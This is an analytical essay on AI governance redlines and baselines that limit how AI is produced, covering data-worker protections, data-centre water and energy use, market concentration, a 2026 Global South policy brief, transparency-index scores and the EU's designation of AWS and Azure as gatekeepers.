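# Redlines for AI Governance: Limits on the Conditions Under Which AI Is Produced

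## What redlines and baselines are

AI governance is the body of laws, company policies and international agreements that control how people build and use artificial intelligence. A redline is a limit beyond which an AI system, or the way companies produce it, is unacceptable. Crossing it should trigger a set consequence, such as a ban on selling the system. Governments and campaigners usually draw redlines around what a system does, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, or what people do with it, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour. A smaller group of proposals covers how AI is produced. These proposals concern who controls the computing power, how much energy and water data centres use, and how employers treat data workers, who label, rate and moderate the content that developers use to train and run AI.

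A baseline is a minimum condition that must always hold, such as "All data workers have enforceable safety protection." Employers owe this protection to every worker, whether or not a product is about to launch. "No company may deploy a system that depends on unprotected exposure of workers to traumatic content" is a redline. It applies to the product and determines when its maker must stop.

The pairing of redlines and baselines comes from civil society groups in the Global South. *AI Governance from the South* (Shobhit S. and Sanjay, 2026) defines baselines as non-negotiable requirements across the whole of AI production, and extends "redline" from forbidden uses to limits that arise when someone breaches a baseline. That definition leaves open whether every breach crosses a redline. Suppose a contractor breaches a baseline by cancelling a month of counselling for forty content moderators.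 If this also crosses the redline, the developer must withdraw a model that millions of people may be using, and the redline is just the baseline with a very heavy penalty. If it doesn't, somebody must decide how many workers must go unprotected, and for how long, before a system "depends" on unprotected exposure. Much of the practical difficulty with redlines on production lies in making that decision.

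### The stages of production

Production starts with companies that mine and refine minerals such as gallium. Chip makers turn the refined materials into processors, and data-centre operators house and power the processors and cool them, often with water. Data workers prepare and check the material from which a model learns. A developer then trains the model, running a very large computation that adjusts it until it responds well, and the developer or its customers deploy it, or put it to use. These steps don't follow a strict order, since rating and moderation continue long after deployment. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls the whole arrangement a "value chain". Unlike a "supply chain", which is a linear flow of materials, a value chain also includes how each step adds value, who has a stake in it and how the steps affect one another.

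A condition of production is structural when it outlasts any one product. For example, if a developer withdraws a chatbot whose raters had no psychological care, the same contractor will probably employ the same raters on the same terms for the next one. By contrast, withdrawing a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent removes the danger that chatbot poses. Structural conditions also tend to persist because whoever benefits from them gains the means to keep them in place.

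Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured market concentration at each stage of AI production, from minerals and chips to models, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the producers' percentage shares. A single producer scores 10,000 (100²), and four equal producers score 2,500 (4 × 25²). Gallium production, where one country makes almost all of the world's supply, scores close to 9,800, while usage of the most advanced AI models scores about 1,150. A regulator who looked only at the models would see a fairly competitive market and miss its dependence on one country's gallium.

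This concentration is structural but not necessarily permanent. Akimitsu found that, for every mineral with reported reserves, concentration was lowest in the ground and highest at the refinery. It therefore comes mostly from where countries built refineries, and other countries could build more.

### Uses, capabilities and conditions of production

A redline can forbid people to use AI for a certain purpose, or it can forbid any system that has a certain capability, whatever its owner intends. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), a short piece by Stuart Russell and other AI specialists, makes a related distinction between uses and behaviours. The EU's limits on AI video surveillance restrict a human use, while a rule that an AI agent must never spy through webcams, even when spying would help with a legitimate request, restricts the system's own behaviour. The Global Call for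 AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement, also concentrates on uses and behaviours.

Existing rules mostly target uses of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) collects 127 prohibitions from the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. Of these, 90 target uses, 24 target capabilities and 13 target outcomes, meaning specified harmful results regardless of design or intent. The paper has no category for conditions of production. Countries may still limit those conditions through other laws, because the paper covers only provisions on general-purpose AI and would not count an ordinary labour statute or water permit, even one that tightly bound a data centre. The count does suggest that lawmakers who write prohibitions specifically for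 AI have mostly not addressed these conditions.

The evidence an inspector needs depends on what the redline limits. An evaluator can test for a capability before release, while forbidden uses usually come to light afterwards. Conditions of production may not show up in the finished model at all. Two identical models trained on the same labels would give the same answers to every test, even if the workers who made the labels for one had counselling and limits on their exposure to disturbing content and the workers for the other had neither. Evidence of these conditions has to come from workplaces, contracts, utility meters and company accounts, and contractors several steps removed from the developer hold much of it.

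A regulator that blocks a model's deployment also acts after workers have seen the traumatic material, so the redline protects workers only if companies expect the block and change their practices beforehand. Excessive water use by a data centre is easier to address, since closing the centre at least stops the water use.

### Other meanings of "baseline"

In research on AI risk, a baseline is often a starting measurement. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method in which analysts first estimate, from historical data, how much damage attackers do without AI, and then estimate how much AI adds. They expect the starting figure to become harder to find as attackers start using AI routinely. A single rule can include both a baseline in this measuring sense, such as the level of an aquifer before anyone builds a data centre, and one in the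 governance sense, such as a guarantee that every household nearby keeps enough water.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres used "baselines" in another sense on 24 November 2026, when he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). "Frontier" here means the most advanced systems. These baselines are close to minimum conditions, but they seem to apply to the finished system and its safety. In the same speech, Guterres raised energy, water, minerals and the concentration of power as sources of conflict and inequality, not as part of the baselines.

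Guterres separated the two more clearly in an earlier speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He put "common baselines" under safety and "red lines" under a separate heading about human rights and keeping humans responsible for high-stakes decisions. He put the environmental footprint of data centres under transparency. That arrangement does not make a redline the breach of a baseline. The blog post *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, on the OECD's AI policy site, merges the two terms and calls global redlines "a crucial minimum baseline". Two people can therefore both ask for baselines and want quite different rules.

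### The six parts of a working redline

A sentence that begins "companies must not" is only the start of a redline. For anyone to apply it, it needs six parts:

1. A condition, which is what has to stay true.
2. An indicator, which is what somebody measures or observes to learn whether the condition still holds.
3. A threshold, which is the point on the indicator, or the event, at which the rule treats the line as crossed.
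4. A monitor, which is the person or body that watches the indicator.
5. A consequence, which is what must follow a crossing, from extra duties to a ban.
6. An enforcer, which is the body with the power to impose the consequence.

For the redline on traumatic content, the condition is that workers who review such content have real protection. The indicator might be the hours each worker spends on it and records of counselling. A lawmaker could set the threshold at, for illustration, two hours a day without access to a psychologist. A labour inspectorate could be the monitor. The consequence is that the developer is not allowed to deploy the system, and the enforcer is whichever authority can stop the deployment. The monitor and enforcer may well be different bodies in different countries, which is one reason to list them separately.

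*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how governments could police agreements on AI hardware, uses three broader categories: rules, an institution to enforce them, and technical means of verification. The more detailed list is useful because each part can fail separately. For example, a meter may be accurate even though nobody has been assigned to read it.

Prohibitions are often incomplete in practice. Of the 127 that Schwab and colleagues collected, 56 percent don't specify who would notice a breach. Of the rest, more than half leave monitoring to the regulated party, and only 14 percent, or roughly eight prohibitions, name another monitor. None of the 127 sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

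The same researchers applied a similar test to duties to report serious AI incidents, arguing that nobody can enforce such a duty unless it has an addressee, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. Only three of the 27 reporting provisions they found state both a deadline and a consequence. Requiring every element is probably a little too strict for redlines. A limit with an indicator and a monitor but no consequence still gives journalists, investors and voters public figures they can use. But even a severe penalty achieves nothing without an indicator, because nobody can establish that a company crossed the limit.

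### Five kinds of threshold

The threshold is the part that varies most from one redline to another.

| Kind of threshold | Example of a crossing |
|---|---|
| Absolute quantity | A developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, the point above which EU law presumes "systemic risk". |
| Ratio | Firms' market shares push the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index above 1,800, where US agencies call a market highly concentrated. |
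| Forbidden conduct | A dominant firm buys a start-up to remove a future competitor. |
| Missing procedure | A company builds a data centre without the free, prior and informed consent of the community. |
| Missing disclosure | A developer deploys a system without verifiable information on the labour conditions behind it. |

Limits on quantities and ratios require a measurement and an agreed number, and the political dispute is usually over the number. Shobhit S. and Sanjay, for example, would forbid AI infrastructure that exceeds "defined ecological thresholds", but they don't define the thresholds. Bans on conduct require proof of what a firm did rather than a number. Sometimes they also require proof of why the firm did it, since a large company can buy a small one for ordinary reasons.

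A missing procedure or disclosure is easier to detect, because an official can begin by asking for the document. A disclosure redline also shifts the burden of proof to the producer, who has to show that a condition holds and whose silence counts against it. But if the rule requires only disclosure, a developer could truthfully report that its moderators have no counselling and still go ahead. To protect the moderators, the rule must require the developer to prove that the protection exists. Consent requirements have a similar weakness, because a company can hold a signed agreement from a community that had no realistic chance to refuse.

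### Sharp lines and vague ones

A precise limit is easy to check but can miss some of the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose a city forbids any data centre to use more than a million litres of water a day. Anyone can read the meter, and operators know before they build whether they will comply. But one operator could build two centres that each use 900,000 litres, and another could stay at half the limit and still dry out the neighbours' wells in a drought. A ban on data centres that place a disproportionate burden on residents would cover both cases, but it would be hard to apply consistently. Operators could not tell in advance whether a project was lawful, and two inspectors might disagree about the same site.

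Redlines on capabilities have the same problem. Jackson and colleagues note that "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the help an AI system might give to someone making a biological weapon, identifies a real concern but is too imprecise for consistent enforcement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a more precise rule, such as requiring developers to train models with fewer than some number of operations, may fail to capture the actual goal of preventing harmful capabilities. The operation count is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for something that is hard to measure. As chips improve and algorithms become more efficient, developers can get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a limit that was suitable when lawmakers chose it gradually stops serving its purpose.

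According to the World Economic Forum piece, a redline should be clear, obviously justified and universal, applying in the same way across places and times. Universality can be hard to achieve for limits on the conditions of production. A ban on AI systems that break into computers can be universal fairly easily, but a limit on water use in litres cannot, because drawing the same amount may be trivial beside a large river and ruinous in a desert. Lawmakers in different countries could instead adopt one formula, such as a maximum share of the water that the local basin replenishes each year, and arrive at different numbers of litres.

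Another way to ease the trade-off is to draw two boundaries. The OECD-hosted post *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends one line below which behaviour is definitely acceptable and another above which it is definitely not, with specialists narrowing the grey area between them case by case. It contrasts "self-replication", which involves identifiable actions, with "power-seeking", which a harmless system might appear to be doing when it asks for more computing power to finish a task. The method carries over fairly easily to water use, with small draws approved automatically, very large ones refused, and operators required to justify anything in between.

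Lawmakers can also use a precise number to create a presumption and keep the vaguer standard as the legal test. In the EU, the test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and a model above the 10²⁵ computation figure is only presumed to have them. A city could likewise make a million litres the point at which an operator has to prove that residents will not suffer, while keeping the power to act against a smaller centre in a dry year. Applying the vaguer standard requires judgement, so the city would need to pay inspectors who understand hydrology.

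## The 2026 Global South proposal

The proposal that pairs baselines with redlines came out of a roundtable in New Delhi on 18 February 2026, held alongside the India AI Impact Summit. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition that campaigns on digital policy for people in the Global South, organised it with seven of its member groups, including Derechos Digitales, Research ICT Africa and the Indian organisation IT for Change. Four partners joined them: the Ada Lovelace Institute, The Future Society, the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, and a research network at the University of Edinburgh. In April, IT for Change published the resulting issue brief, written by two of its staff, Shobhit S. and Sanjay.

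The 49 participants worked on four themes: markets, labour, ecology and democracy. The authors present the brief as a synthesis that builds on those discussions, so the participants did not necessarily all endorse every line. The list of participants includes no AI company, government body or trade union, even though the brief would forbid employers to introduce AI without consulting workers' representatives.

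### Why the brief looks upstream

Most AI rules apply once a product reaches its users. Regulators sort products by risk, ban a few uses and ask for safeguards on the rest. Shobhit S. and Sanjay argue that this is too late, because by the time anyone inspects a chatbot, its developer has already decided where to buy data work and on what terms, and a data-centre operator has already chosen the river basin that will cool the servers. They describe AI as both an infrastructure and a mode of production, meaning that whoever controls the chips, cloud services and data also shapes how other people work and what other countries can build. They give the example of the EU's AI Act, which covers job applicants rejected by a biased algorithm but does not systematically cover the workers who labelled that algorithm's training data. They add that South Africa tried to bring labour and mineral extraction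 into AI governance during its G20 presidency, but that other governments diluted the proposals after advanced economies objected.

This is largely right as a description of AI-specific rules, and it fits the finding by Schwab and colleagues that existing prohibitions target uses, capabilities and outcomes. The brief is less convincing about the cause. It partly blames the growing emphasis on "AI safety", which it argues confines governance to technical and often speculative risks. But a legislature can pass rules on bioweapons and on counselling for moderators in the same year, and it is hard to see how the first would prevent the second. The resistance that the brief documents best, at the G20, came from governments with an economic interest in the current arrangement.

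### Baselines and redlines in four areas

Among the market proposals, one baseline requires that firms, public institutions and researchers have equitable access to computing power, large datasets and skilled people. The matching redline forbids exclusive or preferential control over these inputs where it keeps others from taking a meaningful part in AI development. Another baseline requires competition rules that apply before a court has found any abuse. Its redline forbids governments to allow practices such as self-preferencing (a platform ranks its own product above its rivals'), buying start-ups to remove future competitors, and bundling (the brief's example is Nvidia's sale of chips together with its own CUDA software). A further pair applies mainly to governments, which must use public procurement to build domestic capability and must not adopt AI in ways that entrench their dependence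 on a few firms.

Labour has the most redlines, at nine. The brief's baseline on employment status would give everyone who works on AI production a minimum wage, social security, safety protection and collective bargaining, however they are classified. Platforms often treat data workers as freelancers, so the redline bars firms from using a worker's classification to deny these protections. Another baseline would make lead firms, intermediaries and subcontractors jointly and severally liable for violations, so a worker could recover the whole sum from any one of them. The corresponding redline bars lead firms from shifting all responsibility onto intermediaries. The authors want lead firms to be liable because these firms can move the work elsewhere, as the authors say Meta did when it moved content moderation from Kenya to Ghana after litigation.

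Under one ecological baseline, governments should classify AI systems and infrastructure by their use of energy, water, land and materials. The matching redline bars anything that exceeds "defined ecological thresholds". Another baseline guarantees affected communities and local governments meaningful participation in decisions about land, water and energy, and its redline requires a community's free, prior and informed consent before a project proceeds. The brief cites a court challenge to a Google data centre in Chile as a sign of how contested such decisions have become. A third baseline requires companies to publish the energy, water and material use of each AI system and let independent auditors check the figures. Under its redline, a system without verifiable figures may not operate.

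The democracy proposals look much more like ordinary redlines. One baseline requires transparency about who pays for political messages and whom they target, and its redline forbids deepfakes designed to mislead voters or suppress turnout. Another requires AI surveillance to be necessary, proportionate, and independently overseen, and its redlines forbid mass surveillance, autonomous weapons, and converting civilian AI to surveillance or military use. Nearly all of this concerns what people do with finished systems. The main exception is a ban on extracting sensitive personal data for political profiling, which concerns how companies gather data.

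### Twenty-nine redlines and no numbers

Altogether the brief has 29 redlines in 22 groups. Sorted by the kind of threshold each would need, they look like this:

| Kind of threshold | Markets | Labour | Ecology | Democracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute quantity | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ratio | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forbidden conduct | 4 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 19 |
| Missing procedure | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
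| Missing disclosure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 29 |

Some of these placements are debatable. "Forbidden conduct" includes a few redlines that describe a state of affairs rather than conduct, such as exclusive private control over essential digital infrastructure, which a company may have reached without doing anything unlawful. The only redline classed as a ratio, the ban on market structures that entrench concentration, doesn't specify one, but it's hard to imagine a regulator applying it without using market shares.

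None of the 29 gives a number. This matters most for the two ecological limits. Shobhit S. and Sanjay criticise frameworks such as the EU's AI Act for relying on voluntary disclosure and efficiency gains instead of absolute thresholds for resource use, but they don't set such thresholds either. Their reason is that limits should reflect local ecological conditions, but a formula tied to the local water supply would have allowed for that. The first baseline under "binding ecological limits" repeats an earlier one about community participation almost word for word, apparently through an editing mistake, and no baseline in the group requires anybody to set a limit.

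The redlines lack other details a regulator would need. Only one of the 29 identifies the body that must act. Under it, regulators should not accept sustainability claims based on incomplete or opaque methods. Most of the others state that something "must not be permitted" without specifying whether a labour inspectorate, a competition authority or a planning office would forbid it. A few apply to governments instead of companies, such as the ban on spending public money on training schemes that serve only short-term corporate demand.

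The group on cross-border ecological impacts has baselines but no redline. The baselines call for frameworks that cover energy use and mineral extraction abroad, fair benefit-sharing with affected communities, and protection of their rights over land and water. The omission is surprising, because the brief's central complaint is that the South bears the burdens while the benefits go elsewhere. The reason may be jurisdiction, since a government can refuse a permit for a data centre at home but cannot close a foreign mine. Yet the labour proposals avoid the same obstacle by applying the ban to the product, so that governments should not permit AI systems that depend on offshore labour without minimum standards. A parallel rule, hard to enforce but no harder to draft than the labour ban, could bar systems whose chips contain minerals from communities that received no share of the benefits.

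### How the redlines relate to the baselines

The pairs only partly fit the brief's idea that a redline arises when somebody breaches a baseline.

Some redlines prohibit roughly what the baseline already rules out. If the baseline requires procurement to put domestic capability ahead of dependence on dominant firms, a redline against adopting AI in ways that entrench such dependence adds very little, because a government would usually violate both or neither.

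In the pair on lead firms, by contrast, the redline is much weaker than the baseline. Suppose a court awards a group of moderators $1 million, and local law caps a lead firm's liability at 5 percent of any such award. If the contractor goes bankrupt, the workers collect $50,000. Under joint and several liability they could have claimed the full $1 million from the lead firm, so the cap breaches the baseline. It does not cross the redline, which only prohibits lead firms from passing on "all responsibility", because the firm is still liable for 5 percent.

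A gap between the two can be justified. If crossing a redline means withdrawing a product, it makes sense to reserve redlines for serious breaches and handle smaller ones with fines or compensation. But this redline is poorly placed, because almost any lead firm can keep a token share of responsibility, so almost none would cross it.

Other redlines keep the baseline's requirements and add a consequence for not meeting them. Under the brief, companies would have to assess an AI system's ecological impacts across its whole life, and a system without such an assessment could not be developed or deployed. The assessment would rely heavily on forecasts, because nobody knows before development how many people will use a model or how much electricity their queries will take. The redline on traumatic content has the same structure, and its baseline lists exposure limits, monitoring, psychological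 care and a right to refuse harmful tasks without losing one's livelihood.

Unusually, the consent rule's redline demands more than its baseline. If a town attends every hearing on a proposed data centre, receives all the documents and votes against the project, the operator has met the baseline by giving the town meaningful participation. The operator would still cross the redline by building anyway. A lawmaker who treated redlines purely as breached baselines would therefore lose the consent requirement, which is probably the brief's strongest protection for communities.

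### Which models would pass a disclosure redline

The brief would bar deployment of any AI system without verifiable, system-level disclosure of labour conditions along its value chain. Disclosure redlines are among the easiest to test, because researchers already score what AI companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gives each developer one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses about its main foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other products are built. The index offers a rough way to see which models could be deployed under the redline.

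For the third edition, the team asked 23 companies to report on their flagship model as of May 2025. Seven did, and the team compiled reports from public documents for six more, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Two team members scored every item separately. They agreed 89.4 percent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The team then let companies contest the results. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each.

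One question in the index nearly matches the redline. It covers the pay, location and labour protections of the workers behind a developer's five largest sources of human-generated data. It is one of twelve questions on how companies acquire data, and the scores on those twelve show how several companies did on this one. IBM earned all twelve points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, earned eleven and must have missed the point for disclosing sources of licensed data, which only IBM did. Both companies therefore earned the point for labour practices. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned no points on data acquisition and would fail. Writer, which sells to businesses, earned seven. The remaining companies earned between one (OpenAI's score) and four, so they could have earned the labour point, but their scores don't make it likely.

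Even a point on the index may not satisfy the redline. Wan and colleagues score whether a company discloses something, but they don't visit contractors to check it. For some questions, they also award the point when a developer says it lacks the information and names the party that holds it, or explains that a contract forbids disclosure. That is sensible for an index meant to encourage openness, but a regulator applying the redline would have to reject both answers. The brief also covers the entire value chain, while the index question covers only a developer's main sources of data. On a strict reading, it's possible that none of the thirteen models would pass.

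The parallel redline on ecological disclosure would be just as severe. Ten of the thirteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and AI21 Labs, disclosed none of the key information on the environmental impact of building their models. Meta published an estimate of carbon emissions from training. Only IBM and Writer gave figures for the energy and water used in the final training run. A government that enforced both disclosure redlines based on these scores could be confident about admitting only IBM's model, and only if it read the redlines leniently. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, which is very little by industry standards. Developers disclosed the least about training for the models that outside estimates suggest took the most computing power to train.

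The other developers may still be able to comply. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the variation to company choices. AI21 Labs, for example, published the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. When the researchers first asked companies to submit reports, for the 2024 edition, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions without any legal pressure. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the project, 30 percent of the companies that the team approached in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent a year earlier. The average score fell by 17 points over the same period, although part of the drop may reflect stricter scoring, since 55 of the 100 questions were new. A law that made market access depend on disclosure would probably get companies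 to disclose far more than an index can, but someone would still need to check their answers.

### Objections

The most obvious complaint about the brief is that its terms are too vague to apply. Four of its redlines depend on the word "meaningful", and three depend on whether something will "entrench" a market position or a dependency. Another requires prior assessment and mitigation where AI causes "large-scale" job losses, but sets no threshold. The redline on offshore labour has a subtler problem, because it would bar systems that depend on such labour "without compliance with minimum labor standards and without mechanisms for fair value distribution". A company's lawyer could argue that a system must fail both conditions to be barred, so a firm paying illegal wages could protect itself by contributing to a development fund.

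Defenders can reply that this is an issue brief and that legislation often starts from language like this. Competition law has long used open terms such as "dominance", which courts and agencies interpret case by case. That is a fair answer for most of the labour and market proposals, because existing institutions could interpret their terms. It is weaker for the ecological limits, because courts cannot interpret a threshold that nobody has set.

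A more serious difficulty is that several redlines prohibit conditions that already exist. The brief says that weak enforcement has allowed an oligopoly to become entrenched in AI, and that governments must not permit market structures that entrench concentration. If both statements hold, the industry had already crossed that redline when the brief proposed it. The disclosure redlines would likewise exclude most leading models on the day they took effect. A regulator would then either shut down products that hundreds of millions of people use or, much more probably, find reasons not to enforce the rule.

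Shobhit S. and Sanjay could accept the description and deny that it is an objection to their proposal, since they think current AI production is unacceptable and want to change it. But a ban that every developer violates gives none of them a reason to behave better than its rivals. A workable version would need a start date some years away and requirements that tighten in stages, perhaps beginning with the location and pay of a developer's largest groups of data workers. The brief has no transition period, which seems to be a larger weakness than its vagueness and easier to fix.

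Governments in poorer countries might instead object that they want the investment. The brief acknowledges that many of them promote data centres as a way to grow their economies, and that Indian policy encourages small firms to organise data work to create jobs. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a written submission to the UN, describes "immense pressure on developing countries to catch up in the AI economy". If a European regulator blocked a model because a contractor in a small Indian city had incomplete records, the developer might drop the contractor and generate the data by machine. The contractor's two hundred annotators would then lose poorly protected jobs and gain nothing.

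When one country raises its standards alone, companies can move the work to a neighbouring country. A redline on deployment would remove the advantage of relocating because it covers the work wherever it happens. Moving moderation from Kenya to Ghana, for example, wouldn't help a developer that had to prove the same conditions in either place. But the developer could still replace the workers or bring the work home. To offset the wider loss of investment, the Global Digital Justice Forum proposes public funding, including for a "CERN for AI", a network of research centres around a coordinating hub. The same document, however, describes a crisis in international public finance for development, so this compensation is much less certain than the loss.

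Tucker (2025), in *To Have Democracy, We Must Contest Data*, shares the brief's concern with corporate power but calls for redlines on data rather than on "AI". Tucker, who directs the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, was writing four months before the roundtable, in response to the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Tucker argues that "AI" is a marketing term, and that the executives who decide what it covers are the people whose conduct the law needs to restrain. If makers of "athleisure" were enslaving factory workers, Tucker writes, nobody would try to define and regulate athleisure, because the companies would relabel the clothes. Tucker proposes limits on who may collect which kinds of data and for what purposes, on how much data anyone may amass, and on how many natural resources they may use to process it. Tucker would also ban fundamental dependence on proprietary data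 products in sectors such as healthcare and education.

Much of this overlaps with the brief, which also calls for resource limits and less dependence on a few firms. The worry about relabelling applies to the brief's many redlines that begin with "AI systems", and much less to those on contractual classification or organising, which would bind an employer whatever it called its product. But the brief treats large datasets as an essential input and calls for wider access to them, while Tucker wants companies to hold less data. Sharing a vast store of personal data with universities and start-ups would satisfy the brief's baseline on access but worsen the problem Tucker describes. Tucker doesn't give numbers either, and "data" is hardly easier to define than "AI".

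Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, reach a related conclusion from sociology. They argue that debates over how to define AI, make it safe or regulate it can act as "decoys" that draw attention away from the network of firms and financiers accumulating power. They see more promise in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates how dominant companies deal with others, than in the AI Act, which regulates the technology. This supports the brief's focus on the conditions under which AI is produced. It also suggests a limit to redlines of any sort, because Vertesi and colleagues expect the network to reassemble elsewhere when a regulator acts on only one part of it. The measures they suggest, such as higher taxes on capital gains and stronger antitrust enforcement, are not redlines.

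Tucker says The Future Society was one of three organisations that coordinated the Global Call. It also helped organise the New Delhi roundtable, so at least one group sees no conflict between redlines on dangerous systems and redlines on how companies produce AI.

### The UN Global Dialogue

The coalition took its demands to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, which the UN General Assembly had set up for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share practices. In its May submission, the Global Digital Justice Forum had asked for binding standards of public accountability in place of voluntary safety commitments, and for a precautionary approach as "the baseline for AI development and deployment". It had also backed the UN human rights office's call for moratoria on high-risk systems. It didn't ask for a redline on labour conditions, market concentration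 or resource use.

*Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, which the Forum and the Global South Alliance published on 3 July 2026, is blunter. According to the statement, the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy, and a handful of US and Chinese companies control over 90 percent of AI data-centre capacity. Its five main demands are to end "AI extractivism", to apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (under which richer countries carry heavier duties), to address corporate impunity in AI value chains, to design fairer data governance, and to invest in public computing power. None of these policy directions specifies a point at which a company would have to stop.

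By the end of the month, the baselines still covered the conditions of production, but the redlines no longer did. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which five coalitions including the Global Digital Justice Forum wrote together, repeats the call for non-negotiable baselines on labour, ecology, public accountability and the distribution of value. It also asks for mandatory environmental and human rights assessments across the value chain, with public disclosure. Its redlines cover biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that enables lethal force, and systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They omit the earlier rules against deploying a system without disclosed labour conditions and against exceeding ecological limits. The coalitions base their list on international human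 rights law and a 2024 General Assembly resolution, and they probably had much less agreed text to cite for redlines on conditions of production. Guterres drew a similar division in his speech to the Dialogue.

When the coalitions published the report on 31 July, they were still asking the Dialogue's co-chairs to reflect these points in their official summary. They also wanted governments to make AI's environmental footprint an explicit priority for the second Dialogue.

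## Market concentration and the EU's gatekeeper thresholds

The New Delhi brief's ban on market structures that entrench concentration has no numerical threshold. To apply it, a regulator would need a number that shows when a few firms control too much of the computing power, chips or data that go into AI. Competition authorities already use two measures that might serve. The EU considers a company's size and number of users, while US agencies add up the squares of firms' market shares. Officials designed neither with AI in mind, but in December 2026 the EU extended its system to the two largest cloud providers, which rent out computing power that other companies use to develop and run AI.

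### Who counts as a gatekeeper

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022) regulates "gatekeepers", large companies that stand between other businesses and their customers. A gatekeeper must provide at least one of ten "core platform services", which include search engines, social networks, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. It must also meet three criteria. Article 3 sets numerical thresholds for each criterion, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, presumes that a company above those thresholds meets it.

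| Criterion | Figures that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. The company must also offer the same service in at least three member states. |
| Important gateway for businesses to reach end users | An average of at least 45 million end users a month, and at least 10,000 business users over the year, all in the EU and counted for the last financial year. |
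| Entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Both user figures in each of the last three financial years. |

A company that meets every threshold has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it as a gatekeeper. The company can argue that it is not a gatekeeper despite its numbers, but the Commission may quickly reject any argument that does not "manifestly" call into question the presumption that it is one. Companies may not split a service to stay below the thresholds.

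Under Article 3(8), the Commission must also designate as a gatekeeper any provider of a core platform service that meets the three criteria but not all the numerical thresholds. It weighs factors such as the company's size, its data advantages, how hard it is for customers to switch, and whether the company owns several stages of production. This route is slower, with a twelve-month target for the investigation.

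The list of ten services doesn't include chips, minerals or training data. Selling every AI processor in Europe would not make a company a gatekeeper. The Commission can investigate whether to add a digital service to the list, but adding one requires new legislation. The DMA therefore covers cloud computing but very few other inputs to AI.

### Counting the users of a cloud

User counts work fairly well for a search engine, where each person who makes a query in a given month is an end user and each business with an indexed website is a business user. But *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that cloud providers had avoided designation because most of their business comes from enterprise contracts, which make individual users hard to count.

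The DMA's definitions of users add to the difficulty. An annex defines a cloud provider's end users as those who engaged with its cloud services during the month "in return for any type of remuneration". If a hospital group runs a booking system for two million patients on Microsoft's cloud, the group pays Microsoft, and the patients may not know that Microsoft is involved. The patients probably don't count as end users, and the group may count once. Business users are those that "provided any cloud computing services" hosted on the provider's infrastructure. That describes a firm that sells accounting software over the internet, but it awkwardly describes a hospital, an airline or a bank that rents servers to run its own operations.

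Even a perfectly accurate count of customers would be a poor measure of control over AI inputs, because it would count a developer that rents 50,000 processors to train a model the same as a dentist who rents a little storage for X-rays. A better indicator might be each provider's share of rentable computing capacity, or the time and money a typical customer would need to switch providers. Providers hold the data needed for both measures and have little reason to volunteer it.

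### The investigations of Amazon and Microsoft

On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened market investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, the slower route to gatekeeper designation. According to the European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025), neither service met the thresholds for size, user numbers and market position. The parent companies' size is very unlikely to have been the obstacle, since both were already gatekeepers for other services. The Commission also opened a third investigation into whether the DMA's duties can deal with unfair practices in cloud computing.

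The Commission told Amazon and Microsoft of its provisional view on 25 June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) bases this view on evidence that user counts don't capture. The two companies seemed to have invested far more than their competitors, and their customers appeared to face high switching costs. AI tools and partnerships had also become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". AI was increasing demand for cloud services, and the two companies appeared to keep much of the increase within their own ecosystems.

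The European Commission confirmed these findings on 8 December 2026, about three weeks after the twelve-month target, and designated AWS and Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers. Its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* says that both companies have held a leading position for nearly two decades and that proprietary technical features make it difficult for businesses to leave. The companies have six months to comply.

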